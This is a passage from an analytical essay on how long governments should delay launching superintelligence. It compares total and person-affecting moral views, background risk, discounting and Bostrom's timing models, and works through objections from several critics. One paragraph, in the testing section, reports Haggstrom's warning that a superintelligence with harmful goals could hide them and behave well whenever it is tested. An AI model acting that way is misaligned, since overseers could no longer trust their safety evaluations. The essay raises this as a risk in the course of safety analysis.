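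The end date may also depend on what humanity does. If civilisation is going to destroy itself a certain number of years after reaching some level of technology, reaching that level a year later also postpones the end by a year. Humanity then gets an extra year at 1 unit and loses nothing, so the delay is a small gain. *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats two kinds of ending as very plausible. The timing of some, such as those caused by the sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano, wouldn't depend on humanity's development. The timing of others, such as those caused by nuclear war, exhausted resources or a gradual build-up of bureaucracy, would.

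An accelerationist who relies on the total view therefore has to show both that the future will be better than the present and that humanity will end at a fixed date, however fast it progresses. Ord notes one way around this, since faster progress might help humanity get past dangers it would otherwise have faced in the meantime.

### Background risk

Such dangers change the sums a great deal. Suppose that in every year of waiting there is a constant probability *h* that something other than superintelligence ends civilisation. This is the background risk. After *D* years, the chance that anyone is left to launch anything has fallen by about *h* × *D*. If a good launch leads to a future far more valuable than the present, the rule becomes:

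longest worthwhile delay ≈ Δp ÷ *h*

The length of the future doesn't affect this comparison, because background risk also threatens the whole future. A longer future increases the expected loss from waiting and from a bad launch in the same proportion. The table gives approximate results.

| Cost of each year of delay | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Cut needed to justify a two-year wait |
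|---|---|---|
| One year out of a billion | 10 million years | 0.0000002 points |
| Background risk of 0.01% a year | 100 years | 0.02 points |
| Background risk of 0.1% a year | 10 years | 0.2 points |
| Background risk of 1% a year | 1 year | 2 points |

With a background existential risk of 0.1% a year, a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk justifies a delay of at most ten years, rather than ten million. Barnett rejects a ten-year delay on those terms because of what people now alive would lose. A total-view planner who believed in the 0.1% background risk would be roughly indifferent to it, despite giving full weight to 10²³ future people.

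Much therefore depends on *h*, which nobody has measured well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists pandemics, nuclear war followed by nuclear winter, large asteroids, gamma-ray bursts and supervolcanoes as background risks. It puts the risk from misaligned AI several orders of magnitude above the background rate. If the AI risk is 10% and the yearly background rate is a thousand times smaller, *h* is 0.01%, and cutting the AI risk by one percentage point is worth a century of delay.

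Some estimates are much higher. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, or about 0.2% a year. But that figure covers every cause, presumably including AI, so it overstates the risk that would remain while governments delayed superintelligence.

### When to stop waiting

Background risk also gives a government a rule for ending a delay. Each additional year has a benefit, the fall in launch risk, and a cost, the chance that something else ends civilisation first. That cost matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the government should keep waiting as long as:

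yearly fall in launch risk > *h* × (1 − launch risk)

Suppose the launch risk starts at 10% and researchers remove a tenth of what remains every year, so that it falls to 9%, then 8.1%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the first year of waiting cuts the launch risk by a full point, while the background risk lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by less than a tenth of a point. Each later year cuts the launch risk by less. After about 22 years it is close to 1%, and another year would cut it by only a tenth of a point, so the government should launch. If the background risk were 1% a year, the government should launch after about one year, at a risk of 9%.

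This also explains why rivals may launch earlier than is best for everyone. A government that fears nuclear attack may care mainly about its own survival, so it uses a higher *h* than humanity as a whole faces. With the numbers above, it would accept a 9% risk of killing everyone, while a planner acting for all humanity would wait until the risk was about 1%. A new safety method could raise the total risk if it made the launch just safe enough for such a government to go ahead.

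If the launch risk does not fall at all, the rule favours launching immediately, however dangerous the system is. The size of Δp depends on what people can learn while they wait, and a pause alone may not lower the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a one-year pause in science as humanity enters a dangerous period. In the model, the pause delays that period by a year but doesn't make it any safer. Barnett doubts that delay would meaningfully lower the risk from AI, because he thinks technologies become safer mainly through use.

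### If the danger never ends

The comparison so far has assumed a single risk at launch, followed by a long future if humanity survives. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the case where humanity keeps facing high risks century after century. He finds that believing risk is high then weakens the case for reducing it.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same chance of ending in extinction. The expected future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Someone who thinks the risk is high therefore has much less to lose from a catastrophe this century. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth only about five years of civilisation at its present value if the risk is 20%, and about 50 years if it is 2%.

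Thorstad uses the same arithmetic as Δp ÷ *h* for a different comparison. The rule for delay compares one use of the far future with another, while Thorstad asks whether reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than causes such as relieving poverty. If the expected future is only four centuries long, it probably isn't.

He then tries to restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. Assuming better lives and larger populations in later centuries isn't enough. Even if the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from today, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth only 4.5 present-day centuries. If the value of a century doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth less than one present-day century.

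The assumption that does help is what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, in which humanity faces great danger now but will be much safer if it gets through. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries, then falls to 0.1% a century. The same cut, from 20% to 18%, now adds 16 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the later risk is 0.01%, it adds 160. But if the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the cut adds only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly not get through.

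Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be better off enjoying the time left.

AI-risk advocates who appeal to a vast future need to believe that the danger will end. Thorstad examines some reasons for thinking so and finds them weak. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, for example, people care less about additional consumption as they grow richer and spend more on safety, and existential risk first rises and later falls. Thorstad objects that new technology, more than consumption, drives the risks from AI and engineered diseases. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it.

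Thorstad leaves aside the most relevant reason here, that superintelligence itself might end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every other risk. Many hopes for a good launch rest on something like this. If it is right, the launch is a one-time risk and Bostrom's large future remains plausible. If AI systems could turn against humans in any century, or if each new generation of them brought new hazards, Thorstad's short future is closer to the truth. The continuing risk would also reduce the radical benefits, because people who had stopped ageing would still face a 20% chance of extinction every century.

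### Discounting the future

Economists often give less weight to benefits that arrive later. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, the entire future is worth about 100 years at present value, which affects the rule in the same way as a 1% background risk. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point then justifies one year of delay, so the two-year wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about two points.

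*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) extends an economic model in which people never age but face a constant chance of dying, and this chance alone makes them discount the future exponentially. A chance of extinction has the same effect. Paradoxically, people who acknowledge the risk of extinction therefore have less incentive to prevent it.

Whether to discount for any other reason is a moral question. Ord thinks people should discount money, because future people will probably be richer and gain less from an extra dollar, but this does not apply to welfare itself. Some people simply prefer good things sooner, but Ord answers that in experiments people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches someone else, such as their children or a future generation. He would include the chance of extinction in the probabilities, where a policy can change it. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold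 under some discounting but did not say how much. A constant 1% a year is clearly too much for his ten million years.

Barnett sets the far future aside because he thinks nobody can foresee how a policy will affect it, not because he thinks later people matter less. But the further ahead one looks, the more his approach resembles a discount on the future in practice.

### Shrinking resources and endless pauses

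The universe is expanding, so some distant galaxies that a spacecraft could reach if it left today will be out of reach next year. A delay loses them for good, even if civilisation lasts forever. A rough estimate in this debate is that each year of delay loses one ten-billionth of all reachable resources. If that is right, and the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 9 million years, instead of the 10 million allowed by the simple rule. For a future of a trillion years, the limit falls from 10 billion years to about 100 million. Neither change makes any practical difference to a two-year pause.

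The chance that a pause never ends could greatly change the comparison between delay and losing the future. Opponents of pausing fear that governments would extend a temporary ban by default, since nobody has a method for proving that a new AI system is safe. People who expected AI to take their jobs would also have reason to keep the ban in place. If the best futures require superintelligence, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe, and an accelerationist can use Bostrom's reasoning to argue against the pause.

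If a government thinks its two-year pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the pause must cut the launch risk by almost one percentage point to break even, several million times the two-in-a-billion cut that the simple rule requires. Those who defend a pause can reply that a ban is permanent only if it is never lifted. With no background risk, a century-long ban would lose only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, however, there would be an almost 10% chance that civilisation ended before anyone lifted the ban. The danger of a long ban therefore depends mostly on how safe the world would be without superintelligence.

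### Would an AI takeover lose the future?

All of this treats an AI catastrophe as the loss of the whole future. Barnett's point that AIs might carry civilisation on without humans fits into the rule as one more factor. Let *w* be the share of the future's value that an AI takeover would destroy:

longest worthwhile delay ≈ Δp × *w* × *T*

If an asteroid ended all complex life, the share of the future's value lost, *w*, would be 1, and cutting that risk by one percentage point would justify ten million years of delay. If an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one, *w* is 0.1, and the same cut would justify a million years. A two-year delay would not be worthwhile only if *w* were below one in five million. David Denkenberger makes a similar point in a comment on Barnett's essay, where he thinks it extremely unlikely that the two civilisations would be so nearly equal in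 value.

Background risk makes Barnett's objection much stronger. An asteroid or a nuclear war would leave no AI successors, so *w* applies only to the AI risk. If *w* is 0.1 and background risk is 0.1% a year, a one-year delay has to cut AI risk by about one percentage point to break even, and a two-year delay by about two. People who reject Barnett's conclusion by pointing to the size of the future have to answer his objection and background risk together.

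Some AI catastrophes would leave no successors. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, points out that people could misuse AI to create a biological weapon before AI systems could operate without humans. If that weapon killed everyone, the power stations would eventually fail and the AIs would stop too.

Nobody has settled whether AI successors would be conscious, but doubt alone keeps *w* well above zero. Someone who thinks AI lives have a 50% chance of being as valuable as human lives, and would otherwise be worth nothing, should set *w* at 0.5. Dylan Richardson adds that AI minds might be conscious but very strange. They might have only brief bursts of experience, form a single vast mind, or be mostly in agony. He also guesses, without offering evidence, that there is an even chance they would have no lasting goals, which would make them unlikely to settle the galaxy.

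AIs might also use the future for things that humans would not care about. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wants the future to follow the preferences they would hold after careful reflection, and expects other humans who reflect to arrive at somewhat similar ones. The commenter rejects a simple form of utilitarianism that counts only the amount of welfare. This reply therefore gives up part of Bostrom's original argument to keep its conclusion.

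An accelerationist can answer that AIs learn from human writing and that their developers train them to behave well, so their values would not be random. Barnett observes that current models act ethically in the great majority of interactions with users. This is some evidence that a takeover is unlikely, but much weaker evidence about what AIs would do after one, because AIs that had just killed eight billion people would be very unlike the well-behaved models he describes.

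Barnett also argues that if humans will lose control to AIs sooner or later, preventing a takeover now only postpones that loss, so supporters of a delay have to show that it would make a lasting difference. Denkenberger replies that the stakes remain astronomical even if the chance of eventually losing control is 99.9999999%.

The arithmetic supports him on the first figure but not on the second. If there is a 1% chance that humans who avoid a takeover now will keep control for good, cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point justifies up to 100,000 years of delay in a billion-year future. If the chance is one in a billion, the same cut justifies less than four days. An enormous number of lives is still at stake, but each day of delay also forfeits an enormous number.

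Charlie Guthmann challenges Barnett's claim that very long-run effects are unpredictable. He suggests that someone who went back five million years and learned that humans were coming could have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would decline. Ord gives a more general reason to think extinction is an exception to this unpredictability. It could happen in our own time, nobody could recover from it, and people can act now to prevent it. This reasoning works well for an asteroid. For an AI takeover, it shows that humans would not come back, but not whether the world that followed would be better or worse on an impartial view.

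If there is no reason to expect an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one, the average value of *w* is zero, and the far future gives no reason to wait or hurry in order to avoid a takeover. Barnett cannot use the same uncertainty to dismiss the takeover itself, which would still kill everyone alive today.

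## The comparison when only people now alive count

The case for long delays depended almost entirely on counting people who do not exist yet. On the person-affecting view, only people now alive count, so the comparison is between their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe and their risk of dying from ordinary causes while governments wait.

Bostrom already saw in 2003 that counting only people now alive favours speed. At the end of *Astronomical Waste* he supposed that nobody then alive would live long enough to benefit from settling the galaxies. On that assumption, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive. He called this a large disaster, but roughly the same size as poverty, hunger and disease, so a planner with this view would treat extinction as one very important concern among others.

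But he doubted the supposition. Technological forecasts have a poor record, and he thought it unwise to put the chance of radical life extension within present lifetimes below about 1%. Anyone who benefited might live for billions of years. A 1% chance of a billion years is ten million expected years, though he left open whether extra years lose value as they accumulate. To benefit, people now alive need humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before they die of old age. On the total view, safety takes priority whenever these goals conflict. On the person-affecting view, Bostrom wrote, a planner has to balance them and should emphasise speed. He did not say how much risk the extra speed was worth until his 2026 paper.

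### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as some writers do, because a person who refuses to play is safe, while 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He prefers to compare it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several months, with a small risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health.

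The patient also has to decide when to have the operation. A more skilful surgeon may become available, but the disease could kill the patient first. In the case of superintelligence, safety research corresponds to the better surgeon.

Bostrom's surgery analogy fits some people much better than others. His patient has months to live, while the average person in his model has 40 years left. An 85-year-old with heart failure is in much the same position as the patient. A healthy 25-year-old is more like someone considering a dangerous operation now to prevent a disease of old age. The patient also agrees to the operation and risks only one life, whereas a launch would risk everyone's.

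### The risk cutoff

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. He assumes that people would live for another 40 years on average without it. This is a rounded figure, from a world life expectancy at birth of about 73 years and a median age of a little over 30. After a successful launch, people would have the 1,400 years that go with a healthy 20-year-old's death rate, about 0.07% a year. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy when:

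(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, the risk cutoff. A 3% chance of success is enough because success would make people's remaining lives 35 times as long. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people lived for another 60 on average, the cutoff would be 33%.

The general formula also allows life to become better as well as longer:

cutoff = 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

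- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1/40.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400.
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- *q*₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the death rate is constant, average remaining life is one divided by that rate, so the formula compares the quality and length of life on each path. If a launch doubled the quality of life but added no years, the cutoff would be 50%. If it also raised average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 67%.

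Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative, partly because superintelligence might also reduce deaths from accidents, infections and suicide. But the cutoff applies only to the choice between launching now and never launching. Even when launching now is the better of those two, launching five years later may be much better still.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model therefore allows a delay, during which safety research reduces the launch risk by a fixed fraction of what remains each year. Meanwhile, people keep dying at the rate *m*₀. The formula in his first appendix reduces to a rule for when to stop waiting. A government should launch once the risk has fallen to:

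(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *r* is the speed of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. It is about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10% a year. Applying the formula to a few cases gives these waits:

| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
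| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor almost absent. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, because the danger soon shrinks, and waiting achieves little if research is very slow. For example, if a 50% risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, ten years of waiting would bring it down only to about 45%, while in the model about 22% of the people now alive would die.

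### The two-year wait with Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom does not discuss the two-year case, but his formulas can be applied to it. Launching now at a 10% risk gives people an average of 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 more years. At a death rate of 1/40 a year, 4.9% of them die during a two-year wait. The survivors then face whatever launch risk remains, so the average is about:

0.951 × (1 − remaining risk) × 1,400 + 2

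This equals 1,260 when the remaining risk is about 5.5%. The wait is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 4.5 percentage points, nearly half of the original risk.

However, a death rate of 1/40 is much too high for the next two years. It would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, or about 550,000 a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. His figure comes to 62 million deaths a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. At that rate, 98.5% of people survive the wait, and waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls to about 8.8%. The required reduction is 1.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the earlier figure.

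The discrepancy arises because the real death rate rises steeply with age. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but it puts far too many deaths in the near future. Bostrom's appendix calculates the rate from the average, and the paper never reconciles it with the daily death toll. This does not affect the 97% cutoff, which depends only on the average. It also matters less for delays of several decades, because the people now alive will be older by then and will die at a higher rate.

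For delays of a few years, the discrepancy can reverse the conclusion. If the launch risk is 10% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to launch at once using Bostrom's death rate, but to wait about four or five years using the actual rate.

When only people now alive count, ordinary deaths have the role in the calculation that background risk had on the total view. For a total-view planner who believed in a background risk of 0.1% a year, a two-year wait was justified if it cut the launch risk by 0.2 percentage points. A person-affecting planner needs a cut of 1.2 points, because ordinary causes kill people now alive much faster than 0.1% a year. This sixfold difference is far smaller than the difference between two years and ten million.

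### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year, an average of 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years at present value, and an average of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to about 44%.

Discounting also favours later launches in this version of the model. A year before the launch is as good as a year after it, so people lose nothing by waiting unless they die first. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can favour earlier launches, because impatient people do not want to wait for the improvement.

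A better life after launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point. With 3% discounting and risk falling by 10% a year, immediate launch is best if the risk is below 15%. That threshold rises to 25% if life after launch is twice as good and to 32% if it is ten times as good, but no improvement can push it above about 34%. When the gain is very large, the choice depends mainly on the chance of getting it, so waiting is still better if the fall in risk outweighs the losses from deaths and discounting.

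Bostrom also considers diminishing marginal utility, where each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. He takes a moderate strength for this effect from studies in health economics. The effect favors more caution, so many waits become longer and launching immediately is best in fewer cases. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, it lowers the cutoff for launching now instead of never from about 72% to 61%. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the overall picture.

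### A short pause once the system exists

The models so far assume that a system is ready to launch and that safety improves at a steady rate, and Bostrom thinks neither is realistic. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it in safety research. He expects safety progress to be very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that as researchers run out of easier problems.

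In some of his scenarios, the risk falls at yearly rates of 70%, 25%, 5% and 2% in successive phases. The simpler model's stopping rule, without discounting or quality improvements, gives a different launch level in each phase. The last column uses the actual death rate.

| Time since AGI became available | Yearly fall in risk | Launch if risk is below (death rate 1/40) | Launch if risk is below (death rate 0.76%) |
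|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks or months | 70% | 2% | 0.6% |
| About the next year | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Several years after that | 5% | 32% | 12% |
| Later | 2% | 54% | 25% |

Suppose the very fast phase lasts four months and the system starts with a 10% risk. With Bostrom's death rate, the government should launch at the end of that phase, when the risk is about 7%. With the actual rate, it should wait another year and launch at about 5%. If the system starts at 50%, the best pause with Bostrom's rate is 16 months, after which the government would launch with a 25% chance of killing everyone. With the actual rate, the best pause is about six years if the third phase lasts five years.

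Safety work is so productive just after AGI arrives that even a cautious planner can benefit from getting there sooner. Bostrom lets his planner shorten the years before AGI as well as choose the later pause. In one scenario where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date comes after 1.3 years. He admits that the period before AGI may be hard to change, since it depends on technical difficulty and competition.

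The calculation also changes if death rates change while the government waits. Weaker AI could cause lesser disasters that would raise death rates, but when Bostrom doubles the death rate, the best pauses become only modestly shorter. He also considers a medical breakthrough that cuts the death rate to 1/1,400 without superintelligence. The best pauses then become longer, but not dramatically longer with 3% discounting. With 1.5% discounting they can become much longer, especially if the system is very dangerous.

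### Testing before launch

In another model, the government does not know how dangerous the system is. At first it considers risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. It tests the system whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk.

Leaving aside the safety progress before the test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 50%. Passing one such test lowers the average to about 20%, and failing it raises the average to about 80%. A government that can learn this way should let the results determine the launch date instead of fixing it in advance, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

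The model assumes that a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test. Haggstrom warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a superintelligence with harmful goals might hide them, and he sees growing evidence that current systems can recognise the situation they are in. If a dangerous system can behave well whenever someone is testing it, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than the model assumes. Bostrom also warns that testing is worthwhile only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

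### Who gains from an early launch

Individuals differ from the average. A person of 85 may die during a five-year delay, while a person of 20 probably will not. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose if AI causes a catastrophe and more to gain if it goes well. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. Some moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and he thinks this would usually make the best launch date even earlier.

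One possible exception is the view that a full life lasts about 70 years and further years add little. On that view the young have much to lose from an early launch and the old have little to gain, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom thinks the view is appealing because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which suggests that very old people still value their time.

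### Why he favours speed first and a pause later

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be prepared to slow down before scaling it up and deploying it fully, because a month of safety work probably achieves the most at that stage.

He does not think just any pause would do. If governments pause too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Development might also move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. If computer hardware kept improving during a pause, AI could make a dangerous leap when the pause ended. He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up. But he notes that any current lead is only a few months, shorter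 than many of the pauses in his models.

### What 97% does and does not mean

In Bostrom's model, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. Readers who took this figure as the amount of risk he would accept objected, and he answered that the model shows only the effect on life expectancy. It leaves out risk aversion and how gains and losses are distributed among people, so he built the other models. In a note with the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

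A harder objection starts from footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could stand, more generally, for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A launch might be certain to kill 97% of people, about 7.8 billion, and give the rest lives of 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets the long life. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble worse, because 240 million survivors could rebuild civilisation, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving no one to do so.

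Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He added that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance but leaves survivors and victims with very unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians.

These are good reasons to reject the certain killing, but the reply about killing creates a problem for the main argument. If causing deaths is worse than allowing them, the deaths from a failed launch should count for more than the 170,000 a day during a delay, but the models weight them equally.

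The critic also pointed out that the problem remains in the more careful models. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best plan is then to wait about nine years before launching. People would live another 774 years on average, but there would be a 32% chance that everyone would die. Haggstrom similarly objects that some settings favour launching at once with a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this happens when safety makes no progress, so waiting gains nothing.

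The same critic wrongly suspected that the model would postpone the launch forever, reasoning that a planner who repeated the calculation each year for the people then alive would always choose to wait again. The level of risk at which launching becomes best does not depend on the date, so a planner who recalculates after a year finds that the remaining wait is a year shorter. Bostrom does raise a similar worry in a footnote, that people in power might always be healthy enough to prefer another delay.

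### Future generations

Many critics' strongest objection is that the models leave out people not yet born. By the simple model, a government in 1800 offered the same gamble, with 40 years of remaining life against 1,400, should have accepted a 95% chance of extinction. Almost certainly, none of the eight billion people alive today would have existed, and this would not have counted as a loss in the calculation.

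Bostrom has replied that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible position, not the whole truth, and that working out the consequences of one part at a time is a normal way to do philosophy. In the paper, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He had planned a second analysis that counted future generations, but he set it aside and says he may never complete it.

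Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He thinks readers will remember the recommendation to move fast and that Bostrom can then say he never made it. Other critics observe that the paper's conclusion presents surgery as the appropriate comparison without adding that this holds only from one moral point of view. That criticism seems fair. The title and early sections state the restriction clearly, but a policymaker who read only the statement about surgery could easily miss how much the comparison depends on that restriction.

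A small concern for the future would change the results considerably. In the case above, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of later generations could wait about 22 years instead of nine. The risk of extinction at launch would then be about 16% instead of 32%.

### What else people care about

The models measure how long and how well people live, but people also want their children to do well, and many want the human world to continue after them. Haggstrom thinks the average person, offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for some chance of being killed by AI in 2030, would refuse long before that chance reached 20%. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention asking people for their consent.

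Bostrom does consider concern for family. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose, but they might accept an earlier one for her sake, so he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that this covers only relatives alive now, and so leaves out the wish for humanity to continue.

How strong that wish is remains disputed. Defenders of the paper argue that people have fewer children than they used to and do little about climate change, so they evidently care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Critics reply that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. Bostrom replied to them that governments come closer to benefiting current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but it is compatible with a strong preference against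 extinction. The models give that preference no weight, although most people would care whether humanity went extinct, even if they wouldn't count 10²³ future people equally with themselves.

The models also assume that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone quickly, but some critics fear worse outcomes, such as permanent servitude under a few people who control the AI. The cutoff would be lower if a failed launch could leave people in lives worse than death, or if only some people received the longer lives. If a successful launch extended the lives of one person in ten and left the rest with 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff 77%. At that cutoff, nine out of ten people would face a 77% risk of death for a benefit that went to others.

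### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom recognises that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, would make a long delay much less harmful to people now alive. In his example, people who become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years might prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because their risk of death over that wait would be about the same as over fewer than ten years at present.

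He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, and critics find this odd in a paper that models safety progress in such detail. The omission affects the simple cutoff in a way that is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the proportion of people now alive who would get the 1,400-year life without superintelligence. The cutoff becomes:

(1 − *c*) × 97%

The cutoff is about 87% if *c* is 10% and about 49% if *c* is 50%. So a moderate chance of progress by other means would not overturn the simple result, but a high chance would halve the tolerable risk.

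Critics also mention cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, many of those who die during a delay could later be revived. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but very few people sign up, and he expects the social obstacles to remain. He sees more promise in anti-ageing medicine, although progress has been slow and the treatments might be expensive. He thinks AI short of superintelligence could speed up this research, which he counts as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

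## Diminishing returns and aversion to risk

The 97% cutoff assumes that a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as good as a life of 40. A person can believe that superintelligence would deliver such lives and still reject this assumption because they think gains have diminishing value. On that view, a huge gain can matter less than a smaller loss.

### A ceiling on value

Suppose that the status quo has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and no future is worth more than *B*. If a launch has a probability *x* of ending in catastrophe, it is worth at most (1 − *x*) × *B*. It beats the status quo only if *x* is below:

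cutoff = 1 − 1 ÷ *B*

The cutoff is 97% if *B* is 35, 50% if *B* is 2, and 9% if *B* is 1.1. Someone who sets *B* at 1.1 may be certain that a successful launch would end disease and still refuse a 10% risk, because they consider the gain small compared with what people already have. They can do this without applying different standards of evidence to the benefits and the risks.

A low ceiling is hard to defend, though. If *B* is 1.1, ending cancer, dementia and ageing could make the world at most a tenth better. The parents of a dying child would find that absurd, and an accelerationist can fairly ask whether an AI-risk advocate chose the ceiling to reach a preferred conclusion.

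A ceiling on value also limits losses. If no future is worth more than twice the status quo, the loss from extinction cannot exceed twice the value of the status quo. So an AI-risk advocate who uses a ceiling to reduce the value of the cures cannot also multiply the loss from extinction by 10²³ future people.

In the two-year case, a government with *B* at 1.1 would value an immediate launch at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, slightly less than the status quo. It should not launch until the risk falls below 9%, so it loses nothing by waiting, even if researchers learn nothing. With *B* at 2, an immediate launch is worth 1.8, so waiting again means giving up some benefit.

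### Growth against extinction

Economists can estimate the ceiling, at least for wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

His answer depends mainly on a parameter, γ (gamma), which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption brings only a limited gain.

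Jones sets the scale with American figures. A year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If γ is 2, wellbeing today is then 6 units. Doubling consumption would raise it to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7.

In Jones's simplest model, a planner can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner chooses how long to run it. It is worth running until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption (10% ÷ 1%), up from six today:

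- With log utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
- If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.
- If γ is 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2%.

If the AI is twice as dangerous, the planner stops using it once a year of life is worth five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both risk levels to illustrate the trade-off.

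The model also explains why rich and poor people might disagree about how much risk to accept. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse any yearly risk above about 0.8%.

### When AI also lowers the death rate

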